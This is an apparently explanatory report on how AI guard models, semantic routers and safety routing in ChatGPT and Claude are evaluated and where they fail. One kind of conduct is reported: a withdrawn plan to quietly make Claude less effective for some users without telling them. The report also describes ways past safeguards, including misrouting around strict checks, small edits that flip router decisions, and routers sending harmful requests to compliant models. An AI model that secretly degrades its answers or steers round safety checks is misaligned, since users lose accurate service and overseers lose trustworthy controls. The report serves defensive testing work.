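Harsh and colleagues rank the models by detection rate because they consider misses more serious than false alarms. Qwen3Guard comes first. It detected 83.97% of the harmful texts but also flagged almost half of the harmless ones. The researchers warn that some models miss up to 75% of harmful text, which is the figure for gpt-oss-safeguard. The lowest-ranked model, MetaHateBERT, missed 84%, but it's a hate speech detector and most of the harmful texts weren't hate speech.

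The labels are a serious weakness. RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text, supplied 85% of the test and all of its harmless texts. Perspective, one of the services in the previous section, had scored these texts for several kinds of toxicity, and Harsh and colleagues labelled a text harmful if any score was above 0.5. A guard model's "errors" on these texts are therefore disagreements with another classifier, which also makes errors.

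More than half of the texts labelled harmless scored between 0.4 and 0.5, just below the cut-off, and a similar share of the dataset's harmful texts scored between 0.5 and 0.6. The two groups must therefore contain many almost equally toxic texts that no guard model could reliably separate. Each score was also an average for the prompt and the text that followed it, but the guard models were apparently given only the prompt, so some labels may depend on words the models never received.

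Raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced the harmful share of the test from 91% to 24% and raised Qwen3Guard's detection rate from 71% to 92%. The top models kept their order, which the researchers take as a sign that their results are robust. This supports the ranking, but a developer who needs to know how much harm a filter will miss can't rely on a detection rate that changes by 21 points with the cut-off.

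### Why the two comparisons disagree

Both studies tested Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B, so a difference in model version can't explain why its results differ. In BELLS-O it detected 93.1% of harmful requests with a false-positive rate below 1%. In the larger comparison it detected 68.8% of harmful texts and flagged 25% of harmless ones, but it detected 99% and 100% on that study's two sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. The model seems to recognise explicit requests in both studies but to classify web text differently from Perspective.

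The choice of harmless texts also affects the results. BELLS-O uses 300 plainly harmless texts, which makes every system look better than it is. Three of the four datasets in the larger comparison have no harmless texts, so every flag on them is correct. The fourth has 35,938, many of them borderline.

Some of the misses reflect a difference in policy. Llama Guard caught only 12% of texts labelled as profanity, and a likely reason is that Meta's list of hazards for it has no category for swearing. Harsh and colleagues suggest instead that Llama Guard relies on keywords, because it did much better in categories they consider explicit than in those they consider implicit. But a keyword matcher should have found the profanity easily.

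The two studies also ran the models differently. BELLS-O tested the version of Qwen3Guard with 8 billion parameters, while Harsh and colleagues tested the one with 4 billion. Both studies counted its "controversial" label as harmful. If Harsh and colleagues had counted it as safe, Qwen3Guard's detection rate would have been 46.75%, and it would have ranked tenth instead of first. They also made GuardReasoner, a model trained to reason before giving a verdict, answer in a single word, so its low score may not reflect what it can do.

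Even the template can change how guard models rank. Young tried seven templates on five guard models. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard-8B's varied by only one percentage point. Developers should test the exact template and settings their application will use.

BELLS-O is the better guide for a filter that checks requests to a chatbot, because people read and labeled each request and its texts are closer to what such a filter receives. But its requests are mostly short, direct and in English, so it doesn't show how the same models perform on less familiar text.

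### A fall on newly written prompts

Young compared guard models on 1,300 prompts from published datasets and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the published prompts, 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points, so Young considers it the model that generalises best.

These figures are the percentage of verdicts that were correct across harmful and harmless prompts, and the two sets contain very different proportions of each. The sources Young lists add up to 100 prompts too many, but the results fit a public set of 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The new set has 135 harmful and 10 harmless ones. A guard model that flagged nothing would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, even though it behaved identically on both.

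Detection rates allow a fairer comparison. The published totals don't show how many of the ten new harmless prompts each model let through, so the rates below are ranges that cover every possibility.

| Model | Accuracy: public / new | Detection: public | Detection: new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% / 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% / 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
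| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% / 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% / 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard's fall remains almost as large. Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell by 26 points, but its detection rate fell little or not at all, so its apparent decline came from the mix of prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B detected about half of the harmful prompts in each set. The small gap between its two results is not a good reason to choose it, because Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B detected many more of the harmful public prompts and a similar share of the new ones.

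Young also recommends considering smaller models, partly because Llama Guard 3's 1B version was more accurate than its 8B version (59.9% against 48.4%). The smaller model flagged 58% of harmful prompts and 36% of harmless ones, while the larger flagged 22% and 3%. About two thirds of Young's prompts were harmful, so a model that flags more of both kinds can score a higher accuracy. In the tests by Kang and colleagues, the 1B version detected 44% to 53% of harmful texts in every subject area. Its F1 scores suggest that it flagged about the same share of harmless texts, which would make it no better than chance.

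The new prompts may also have been harder. Young wrote them in styles expected to defeat guard models and acknowledges that this may have biased the set. Some labels are open to dispute. For example, the paper's figures include a general question about defences against manipulation, which many policies would allow. The fall shows that Qwen3Guard handles this kind of prompt badly, but it doesn't establish the reason.

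### Holding out whole datasets

One possible reason is contamination, where the test texts, or close copies of them, were in the training data. The model may then recognise them without having learned to detect similar harm. Another is shortcut learning, where a model relies on features that predict the label in its training data but have nothing to do with harm. If every email in the training data is harmless, for example, a classifier can learn to pass anything that looks like an email.

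Fomin studied shortcut learning in classifiers whose training data was fully known. As in the study by Shire and Kim, the classifiers read the internal states of a language model. They detected harmful requests and attacks. The data came from 18 public datasets with about 105,000 texts. Six datasets were entirely harmful and five entirely harmless, so a classifier could label texts from those datasets correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from.

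The usual test, cross-validation, splits the texts into five parts, trains a classifier on four and tests it on the fifth, so every dataset contributes to both training and testing. Fomin compared this with testing on each dataset in turn after training on all the others. With Llama-3.1-8B, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.996 in cross-validation to 0.912 on held-out datasets. This means that when a harmful text was paired with a harmless one, the harmless one scored higher 8.8% of the time, up from 0.4%. The area also fell for the three other language models in the main comparison, by 0.08 to 0.165.

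The effect on a single kind of text could be much larger. In a collection of ordinary business emails, the false-positive rate was 0.8% when the classifier had trained on other emails from the collection and 17.4% when it hadn't. Results also varied within a category. The classifier detected 91% of one held-out set of harmful requests but only 43% of another, so a classifier's success on one unfamiliar dataset is weak evidence that it will succeed on another.

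Shortcuts were available, since a separate classifier identified a text's source dataset 96.6% of the time. The gap isn't limited to datasets with only one label. It was still 12.5 points of accuracy on five datasets with mixed labels. Removing the 14 features that looked most like shortcuts changed the area under the curve by only 0.1 points, but the classifier may have found the same information elsewhere. Fomin doesn't claim that those features caused the gap. The best of seven standard remedies improved accuracy by only 0.7 points.

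Fomin's results show what the classifiers' training missed, but they don't give a failure rate for commercial guard models. They also cover only ordinary differences between datasets, so a classifier that passes this test could still fail against someone who deliberately tries to fool it.

### Separating contamination from shortcuts

A developer can distinguish the two causes by testing a guard model on three sets of texts: the published ones, new ones written in the same way or taken from the same source, and new ones from a different source.

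| Test set | Detection if contamination is the cause | Detection if shortcuts are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Published texts | high | high |
| New texts, same kind of source | low | high |
| New texts, different source | low | low |

The middle row separates these explanations. Fomin had a set of this kind because six of the datasets came with test texts that the classifiers never trained on. The area under the curve on these texts was 0.997, and it fell only when the whole dataset was unfamiliar, so memorised test texts can't explain the drop. Young had only the first and last sets, and accepts that the study can't prove contamination. BELLS-O's comparison of published and handwritten requests has the same limitation.

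With 100 harmful texts in each set, a fall from 90% to 75% would be unlikely to be due to chance. Both causes may be present, in which case detection falls at each step. The last set may also be harder. To check this, the developer can ask several people to label all three sets independently. If they disagree much more often about the last set, ambiguity probably explains part of the fall.

If the guard model has memorised a benchmark, the developer needs a private test set to measure its performance properly. If the model relies on shortcuts, the developer also needs training examples from more varied sources, especially the application itself.

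### Subjects and regional language

A guard model's average can also hide large differences between subjects. Kang and colleagues tested 19 guardrails on violations of rules from eight fields. Here are some of the detection rates:

| Guardrail | Online communities | Finance | Privacy law (GDPR) | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 49% | 83% | 60% | 36% | 86% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60% | 61% | 3% | 29% | 76% |
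| Granite Guardian 3B | 87% | 86% | 88% | 55% | 90% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

Microsoft's service does badly because its four categories don't include most of these violations. A bank that relied on it would have almost no protection against financial misconduct, even if the classifier worked as Microsoft intended.

The newer Llama Guard detected more violations in online communities but far fewer breaches of privacy law. Its F1 score for privacy law fell from 64 to 6, so any reduction in false alarms didn't make up for the breaches it missed. Upgrading a guard model can therefore introduce a new blind spot.

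Detection rates alone don't show how often a model flags harmless text. In finance, Llama Guard 2 and Granite Guardian 3B detected similar shares of the harmful texts, 83% and 86%. If half of the test texts were harmless, as the balanced design suggests, their F1 scores imply that Llama Guard 2 also flagged about 74% of the harmless texts and Granite Guardian about 4%. On online communities, Granite Guardian's false-positive rate was about 59%. The benchmark's harmless texts deliberately resemble the harmful ones, so false-positive rates would probably be lower in ordinary use.

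Regional language can cause failures within a single subject. Chu and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on 665 Taiwanese texts, and it missed 58 of the 133 harmful ones. About 69% of the misses were in a style of question common on Taiwanese forums, which looks like idle curiosity but often serves to insult or provoke. This doesn't establish that the style is a blind spot, because the style may have been just as common among all the harmful texts, many of which came from such a forum.

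Qwen3Guard had the opposite problem, flagging 21 harmless texts in strict mode, 18 of them about politics. One was a request for a neutral statement about the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president. Qwen3Guard's training data included about 107,000 Chinese prompts, but Chu and colleagues note that the data didn't distinguish between Chinese-speaking regions. A request that is sensitive in one region may be ordinary political discussion in another.

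After retraining on Taiwanese texts, Llama Guard's detection rate (recall) rose from 56.4% to 94.0%. The area under its precision-recall curve also rose, from 0.654 to 0.970, so the original model's problem wasn't just a badly chosen threshold. A version trained on 1,078 texts had a detection rate of 97.7% and a false-positive rate of 1.7%, which suggests developers don't need a very large dataset.

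These gains may partly reflect shortcuts. Nearly half of the harmful texts in the collection were harmless requests that a language model had rewritten as harmful ones, and that model's style could help the retrained model recognise them. Two moderation services had given the harmless texts low scores, so they were probably easy to classify. Fomin's method would provide a stricter test than texts from the same collection. It would involve retraining the model without the machine-written texts, then measuring how many harmful texts written by people it detects on a forum not used in training.

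## How semantic routers choose a route, and how misrouting is measured

In an application with several routes, the router decides which checks a request gets and which model answers it, so a misrouted request can bypass a guard model that would have caught it.

### From a request to a route

The developer of a semantic router writes a few example requests for each route. An embedding model then turns each example into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The model is trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions.

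The router handles a new request in four steps:

1. It turns the request into a vector, q.
2. It calculates the cosine similarity between q and the vector e of every stored example: cos(q, e) = (q · e) / (|q| |e|).
3. It scores each route by its most similar example and picks the route with the highest score.
4. If that score is above the route's threshold, the router uses the route. Otherwise it uses the fallback.

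The router finds q · e by multiplying the corresponding numbers in the two vectors and adding the results. |q| and |e| are the vectors' lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Two vectors that point in the same direction score 1, and two at right angles score 0. Real vectors often contain more than a thousand numbers.

Aurelio, the company behind the Python library Semantic Router, describes essentially this procedure. The library can also combine the scores of several similar examples instead of using only the closest one.

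Suppose a pharmacy's chat assistant has a medication route with strict checks, an orders route, and a fallback with fewer checks. The medication and orders routes each have a threshold of 0.75. The scores below are invented.

| Request | Medication | Orders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can I take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets? | 0.78 | 0.41 | medication route |
| I'm on tablets for my blood pressure. Is Nurofen OK? | 0.73 | 0.44 | fallback |

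Nurofen is a brand of ibuprofen, so the two questions mean the same thing. The second misses the strict checks by 0.02.

The word "strict" can cause confusion when developers set thresholds. In one example, Aurelio sets a threshold of 0.75 for the whole router and 0.8, which it calls stricter, for a single route. A higher threshold makes a route harder to reach. The pharmacy wants strict checks on medication questions, so it needs a lower threshold for that route. At 0.70, both questions would have reached the route.

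The result also depends on how much of the conversation the router reads. API7's *Semantic Routing* describes a commercial router that compares only the user's latest message with the stored examples. In a conversation about doses, a follow-up such as "And for a child?" could go to the default model because it doesn't mention medicine. Single questions won't reveal this problem, so the test set has to include whole conversations.

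### Thresholds and the fallback

Aurelio's *Threshold Optimization* shows how much thresholds affect accuracy. The example router has four routes (politics, small talk, mathematics and biology), each with five or six stored examples. With every threshold at the default of 0.5, it handled 23 of 66 test requests correctly, or 35%. After the library searched for better thresholds, accuracy rose to 89%.

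The library chose and tested the thresholds on the same 66 requests, so the 89% is probably too high for new ones. It may also hide a complete failure of the fallback, because only seven of the 66 requests belong to none of the four routes. A router that never used its fallback but routed the other 59 requests correctly would also score 89%. The accuracy alone doesn't show whether that happened, but the new threshold for politics was only 0.05, which would reject very little. A developer who depends on the fallback should report its results separately and test it with far more than seven requests.

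A software update can also remove the fallback. According to Aurelio's *Migrating from 0.x to 1.0*, earlier versions of the library had default thresholds, so an off-topic question such as "what's the capital of australia?" usually matched no route. Version 1.0 has no threshold unless the developer sets one, so the router picks the closest route however weak the match. Aurelio warns developers who rely on a fallback to add a threshold before release.

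The new version can also calibrate its similarity scores. Calibration changes what a threshold means, so developers can't copy their old thresholds. They need to calibrate the router on requests that aren't among its stored examples, because a stored example matches itself almost perfectly, which would make the lower scores of real requests look unreliable.

Version 1.0 also increased the default weight given to meaning from 0.3 to 0.7 in routers that combine similarity of meaning with keyword matching. This change raised accuracy by up to 17 points on Aurelio's own test sets, so an upgrade can reroute many requests even if the developer changes nothing else.

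### Trained classifiers and routers that choose by cost

Some routers use a trained classifier instead of stored examples. The classifier learns from many labelled requests and returns a score for each route. It can learn distinctions that similarity scores miss, but adding a route usually means collecting more labelled requests and retraining it, whereas a semantic router needs only a few new examples.

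*Neural Router* separates routers that match a request to an intention from those that choose a model to balance cost against quality (*Neural Router* (2026) itself is about a third use, matching published content to subscribers). Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, give the usual rule for the second kind. The router picks the model with the highest value of

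predicted quality − λ × predicted cost,

where λ sets how much the cost matters. Suppose an expensive model has a 90% chance of answering correctly for 2 cents, and a cheap one has an 80% chance for 0.2 cents. With costs in dollars and λ at 10, the expensive model scores 0.70 and the cheap one 0.78, so the cheap model gets the request. With λ at 2, the scores are 0.86 and 0.80, and the expensive model gets it.

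This formula takes no account of harm. If a harmful request looks easy, the router may send it to the cheap model, even if that model is much more likely to comply. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, found this pattern in April 2025. They tested three open routers trained on people's preferences between models' answers, and two commercial routers from Amazon. For 50 harmful requests, they recorded how often each router chose the stronger of its two models:

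| Router | Harmful requests sent to the stronger model |
|---|---|
| Open, matrix factorisation | 4% |
| Open, BERT classifier | 8% |
| Open, language model as classifier | 48% |
| Amazon, for Meta's models | 69.3% |
| Amazon, for Anthropic's models | 10% |

Choosing at random would give about 50%. The open routers chose between GPT-4o, which refused all the harmful requests in their plain wording, and Mistral-7B, which complied with all of them. With the first router, 48 of the 50 requests would therefore have received a harmful answer, compared with none if GPT-4o had handled them all.

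These results are historical, since all of the models are now old. The 69.3% is also doubtful, because no whole number out of 50 gives that percentage. The 10% isn't necessarily a bad result, because "stronger" here means better at answering in general, and the study doesn't report whether Anthropic's smaller model would have complied. Kassem and colleagues suspect that the open routers' training data caused the problem, but they describe that data inconsistently, so the cause remains unclear.

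The open routers seemed to respond to a request's subject more than its difficulty. Two of them sent every simple coding exercise to GPT-4o, although the weaker model could have answered just as well. Newer commercial routers have a similar weakness. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them in 14 settings and found that most sent nearly all the questions from a given source to one model, regardless of difficulty.

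Deliberately worded requests can also steer routers. In one of Kassem and colleagues' tests, small edits changed the chosen model for an average of 98% of requests.

### Intended and actual routes

To map a router's boundaries, a tester writes requests with known correct routes and records where each one goes. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates*, describe a routing language in which developers can write such tests alongside the routes themselves. This table shows invented results for the pharmacy, with 100 requests in each row:

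| Intended route | Went to medication | Went to orders | Went to fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 82 | 3 | 15 |
| Orders | 6 | 90 | 4 |
| Neither (fallback) | 9 | 5 | 86 |

The router is right 258 times out of 300, or 86%. But 18 medication questions miss the strict checks, which is much worse than sending a question about a parcel through checks it doesn't need. The tester can assign a penalty to each kind of error, as when choosing a moderation threshold. If the penalty is 20 points for a missed check and one point for any other error, the 18 missed checks add 360 points and the other 24 errors add 24, for a total of 384.

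Now suppose the developer lowers the medication threshold and gets these results:

| Intended route | Went to medication | Went to orders | Went to fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 92 | 2 | 6 |
| Orders | 14 | 83 | 3 |
| Neither (fallback) | 21 | 4 | 75 |

Accuracy falls to 83%, but the total penalty also falls, to 202 points, because only eight medication questions miss the checks. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected this improvement.

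The mix of real traffic may reverse the decision again. Suppose 200 of 10,000 requests concern medication and the rest are split evenly between the other two rows. The original threshold then incurs 1,896 penalty points and the lower one 2,378, because the lower threshold sends 1,715 non-medication requests through the strict checks.

### Paraphrases, margins and requests that fit no route

The table of intended and actual routes doesn't show how close the correct decisions were to going wrong. One way to find out is to write several paraphrases of each request, have another person confirm that they mean the same thing, and count how often they all take the same route. Kassem and colleagues use a related measure, the flipping rate:

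flipping rate = requests whose route changes after an edit / all requests edited.

If an edit preserves the meaning and the correct route but the router changes its decision, at least one of the two decisions was wrong. A low flipping rate isn't enough to show that a router works well, since one that sends everything to the fallback never changes its decision. The tester should also count changes into and out of the strict route separately. In the pharmacy example, swapping the orders route for the fallback would matter much less than losing the medication checks.

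A small margin between the top two scores is another warning sign. If a request scores 0.78 for medication and 0.77 for orders, a slight change in wording could switch the route. The Nurofen question had a wide margin of 0.29 but still went to the fallback, because its best score was just below the threshold. The tester therefore needs to record both the margin and the best score's distance from the threshold.

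*SeLMRoute* (2026) compared how well the margin and entropy identify likely mistakes by routers that choose between models. Entropy measures how uncertain the router was when it characterised the request. The paper ranked requests from most to least certain, then averaged the error rate as the router accepted more of them. Entropy did slightly better, with an average of 0.090 against 0.097 for the margin (lower is better). Either measure could help a tester choose which requests to examine first.

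A warning threshold based on these measures may stop working on unfamiliar subjects, so a developer can't assume that the router will recognise unfamiliar requests and send them to the fallback. *SeLMRoute* set an entropy threshold using familiar requests and rejected any request above it. The same threshold produced no meaningful gain in accuracy on a held-out subject.

The test set needs requests outside every route for the same reason. Some should be close to a route. A question about a capital city is an easy test for a pharmacy's router, but questions about medicines for pets would be harder, and the developer has to decide whether they belong on the medication route. The tester then reports how often outside requests wrongly enter a route and how often requests that belong on a route wrongly fall back.

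### Where routes usually fail

Routes often overlap. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a physics question scores 0.52 for mathematics and 0.89 for science. Both scores are above the threshold of 0.5, so the question goes to the mathematics route, which has the higher priority. This can't happen in a router that always picks the highest score, but many developers use priorities to make sure that certain rules come first.

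A developer can check for overlap before sending any requests. Suppose each route has a single central vector and accepts every request within a certain angle of it. Two routes can overlap if the angle between their centres is less than

arccos(threshold 1) + arccos(threshold 2).

A threshold of 0.75 corresponds to an angle of about 41°, so two routes with that threshold can overlap if their centres are less than 83° apart. That angle corresponds to a similarity of only about 0.13, so even loosely related routes can overlap. Only testing can reveal how many real requests fall in the overlap.

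Liu and colleagues propose converting the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of route i = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σ exp(sⱼ/T),

where sᵢ is the route's similarity score, the sum covers all the routes, and a small T exaggerates the differences. With only the two routes above and T at 0.1, science gets a share of about 98% and mathematics 2%, so only science passes a threshold of 0.5. Liu and colleagues claim that with k routes, any threshold above 1/k leaves at most one winner. That isn't true in general. Three routes could have shares of 45%, 45% and 10%, and two of them would exceed one third. The threshold has to be at least 0.5 to rule this out.

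This method also discards the information that the fallback needs. The shares depend only on the differences between scores, so an off-topic request with scores of 0.05 and 0.42 would get the same 98% and 2%. A developer who uses shares to settle overlaps still needs a threshold on the original scores.

Requests can miss their route when its examples cover too few kinds of request. *Outcome-Aware Tool Selection for Semantic Routers* (2026) studied routers that choose between software tools, with each tool represented by one vector. A single vector can't represent a tool with several distinct uses, and a poorly worded description makes the router select a useful tool too rarely. On one benchmark, plain keyword matching ranked the tools slightly better than embeddings did (0.853 against 0.834, where 1 is perfect). The pharmacy's medication route would have a similar problem if all its examples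 were about side effects and none were about doses. It also needs examples that include brand names, slang and misspellings.

A mixed request can match neither of two routes, even if each would accept its part of the request alone. Suppose the vectors for medication and orders are at right angles, and a customer asks about a late parcel and a drug interaction in one message. If the message's vector is halfway between the two, its similarity to each is 1/√2, or about 0.71, which is below the pharmacy's threshold of 0.75, so the message goes to the fallback. Real vectors aren't this tidy, but a tester can easily check for the problem by joining pairs of requests that the router handles correctly on their own. One remedy is to route each sentence separately and apply the strictest checks that any sentence requires.

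Negation is difficult for embedding models because it can reverse a sentence's meaning while leaving most of its words unchanged. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have highly similar vectors. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compared a sentence about obesity research with a paraphrase and a negation of it. Most of the embedding models it tried did not give the paraphrase a much higher similarity score than the negation.

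*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tested a safety check that approves a rewritten instruction if it is similar enough to the original. The check approved all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One of them changed an instruction to withhold a study drug into one to administer it, and scored 0.96, above the threshold of 0.60. The check also approved all 15 faithful rewrites, so the threshold was clearly too low. Raising it hardly helped, because even the best threshold gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on each kind of rewrite) of at most 0.58, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

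Some other embedding models did better in Frias's tests, and the two strongest had areas under the ROC curve of 0.79 to 0.90 when the reversed and faithful versions shared about as many words with the original. The test sets were small, and the tests did not involve a router. Negation matters for routing when two routes handle opposite requests, such as cancelling an order and keeping it. For many routes it doesn't, since "Should I take this with food?" and "Should I not take this with food?" both belong on the medication route.

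Language can affect similarity more than subject does. Torti and colleagues cite earlier work on a router that used a language model's internal states, where standard methods grouped requests more by language and format than by topic. A Spanish question about medicines might then be closest to whichever route contains Spanish examples. To test for this, speakers of each language can write equivalent requests, and the tester can compare how often each version reaches the intended route. If Spanish requests often go to the fallback route, the developer can add Spanish examples to every route and repeat the test with new requests.

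### What to compare a router with

A router that makes few mistakes may still perform no better than one good model handling every request. Researchers therefore compare routers with the best single model, but the result depends on which data they use to choose that model.

Suppose Model A gives harmful answers to 4% of the training requests, and Model B to 10%. The test requests belong to a new category, on which A's rate is 20% and B's is 2%. A router's rate on them is 12%, which is ten points worse than B's but eight points better than A's. A developer choosing a model before release would have picked A, because only the test results show that B is better on the new category.

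Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, measured this effect with the recorded answers of 44 models to 393 harmful requests from HELM Safety, a public benchmark. They counted an answer as harmful if either of two language-model judges did. They held out whole categories of harm in turn and trained a router on the rest to predict, from the text of a request, how likely each model was to answer harmfully. They also tried smaller pools of models. The table shows average harm rates on the held-out categories:

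| Choice of model | Two models in the pool | All 44 models |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model, picked with the test answers | 18.7% | 0.0% |
| Router | 22.3% | 8.2% |
| Best single model, picked on training data | 23.0% | 11.3% |

With all 44 models, the router's harm rate is 0.082 higher than that of the model picked using the test answers, and 0.031 lower than that of the model picked on training data. Whether the router looks harmful or useful therefore depends on which model it is compared with. No router could have beaten the model picked using the test answers, because in every test round at least one of the 44 models gave no harmful answers, and this method always picked such a model.

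The second comparison is the fair one, because a developer could have made that choice. But it compares two ways of picking a single model, so it doesn't show that choosing a model for each request helped. The router had a setting that controlled how much its choice depended on the individual request. With 44 models, tuning on the training data reduced this setting to zero in all five rounds, so the router sent every request in a round to the same model. In three rounds this was also the model picked on training data, so the whole 0.031 advantage came from the other two.

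The router did better when the test requests came from the same categories as the training requests. On average, it beat even the single model picked using the test answers, though picking that way lowered the single model's harm rate by only 0.3 to 3 points. The area under the ROC curve for the router's predictions was 0.86, compared with 0.65 on held-out categories. Fomin found a similar drop in classifiers tested on unfamiliar datasets. Routing might therefore help a developer whose users keep making the same kinds of request, but a safety router also has to handle kinds of harmful request that the developer did not foresee.

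The exact size of the effect is uncertain. With all 44 models, the gap between the two single-model choices was 11.3 points when either judge's verdict counted, but only 1.2 points with the GPT judge alone. For pools of two models, holding out categories increased the gap by 4.1 points, but by only 1.1 when the copyright category was removed. Bhatti and Vaddina repeated the test on seven sets of safety data, and only three met the standard they had set in advance. In a large benchmark of general routing, using the test answers to pick the best model made no difference when the full pool was available. A tester should still pick the comparison model on training data, since this avoids the problem and takes no extra work.

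Routers that choose by cost also struggle to beat simple alternatives. Torti and colleagues held out whole types of task from a benchmark with 11 models and about 35,000 requests. A router that used the 100 training requests with the most similar embeddings scored 0.6615 for quality after a deduction for cost, while the single model that did best on the training data scored 0.6618. For a typical held-out request, 78% of those 100 neighbours came from one other type of task, which was often a poor guide to the best model. Replacing the embeddings with a language model's internal states raised the router's score to 0.7007, so better vectors can help with unfamiliar requests.

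Wang and colleagues instead compared the router with a random mix of two models at the same average cost. None of the 14 router settings beat the mix, and 13 were significantly less accurate, by 1.4 to 10.5 percentage points. The researchers chose the two models partly for their measured accuracy. If they measured it on the evaluation questions, the mix also benefited somewhat from hindsight, though this is unlikely to explain a gap of ten points.

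For a safety router, the comparison also has to include harmless requests, because the model with the lowest harm rate in Bhatti and Vaddina's pool refused them 1.62 times as often as the median model.

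## Safety routing in ChatGPT and Claude, and the legitimate requests it diverts

ChatGPT and Claude both send some requests, including some harmless ones, to a different model for safety reasons. People with harmless requests usually still get an answer, but it comes from a model they didn't choose and may be worse. OpenAI and Anthropic have each disclosed part of how their systems work.

### ChatGPT's router for sensitive conversations

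ChatGPT already had a router that chose between fast chat models and slower reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that the router would soon also send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI said it was doing this because reasoning models had followed its safety guidelines more consistently in tests.

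Later that month, users noticed that models they hadn't selected were answering some of their messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed that OpenAI had started testing the system. The programmer Willison (2025) reproduced his statement on his blog. The router works message by message, each switch is temporary, and ChatGPT names the active model if the user asks. Turley described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which covers much more than acute distress. Switching models for a happy message about a wedding would be a false alarm if the trigger is acute distress, but arguably correct if it is any emotional topic. People outside OpenAI would have to choose one of these definitions before they could calculate a false-positive rate.

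According to the news site The Decoder, users identified a model called "gpt-5-chat-safety" that took over emotional messages, and a second one that seemed to handle possibly illegal requests. Much of the detail comes from *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025), which covers 48 interactions. In one pair, a plain request to condense a reply stayed with the selected model, while a similar request that began with praise and used "Nexus", the user's name for ChatGPT, went to the safety model. Lex concludes that any emotional or personal wording triggers the router.

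These anecdotal records suggest that the router diverted some harmless messages, but they can't show how often this happened to other users. The pair is also a weak experiment, because OpenAI's router considers the whole conversation, so an earlier message may have caused the switch. A better test would repeat many such pairs, with the same conversation before each final message.

A router like this will divert many people who are not in distress, because the messages it is meant to catch are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, even if a classifier detected 90% of these messages and wrongly flagged only 0.5% of the rest (both figures are invented), about 92% of its flags would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote and accepts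 some false positives in order to get useful recall.

How much a false alarm matters depends on which model takes over. Clinicians judged that an updated GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance on AI. That is a good reason to move a distressed user from GPT-4o to GPT-5, but it is little evidence that the switch helps the person with the wedding, who may have preferred GPT-4o's style. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so the improvement is hard to measure precisely.

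It is unclear how ChatGPT now routes sensitive messages. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, in October 2025 the company began sending them to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, when the user had selected automatic routing or a non-reasoning model. OpenAI had updated GPT-5 Instant and considered it as good as the reasoning model for such conversations. OpenAI retired GPT-5 Instant and GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and its release notes up to August contain no later entry on safety routing.

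OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a different approach and doesn't mention switching models. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to notice risk that builds up over a conversation, and gave it short "safety summaries" of relevant earlier conversations. OpenAI also checked for overreaction. In its internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers with and without the summaries, but that average could hide a worse experience for a small group, such as people who write about grief.

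OpenAI has also chosen to accept that errors in estimating users' ages will place some adults under restrictions meant for teenagers. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a planned system that gives people under 18 a more restricted version of ChatGPT. Anyone whose age the system isn't confident about gets that version too, though adults will be able to lift the restrictions by verifying their age.

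### How Claude's fallbacks became visible

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations, but has more safeguards. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answered instead, and the user was notified of the switch.

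*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage about a fourth safeguard from the system card, the technical report that accompanied the model. If someone asked for help developing frontier language models, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective without telling the user. Possible methods included changing the prompt and adjusting the model itself. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

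Researchers objected strongly, and Anthropic reversed the decision within days. Willison (2026) quotes its apology and explanation in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. It had believed that it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly, with very few false positives, and release the model sooner. These requests now fall back visibly to another model.

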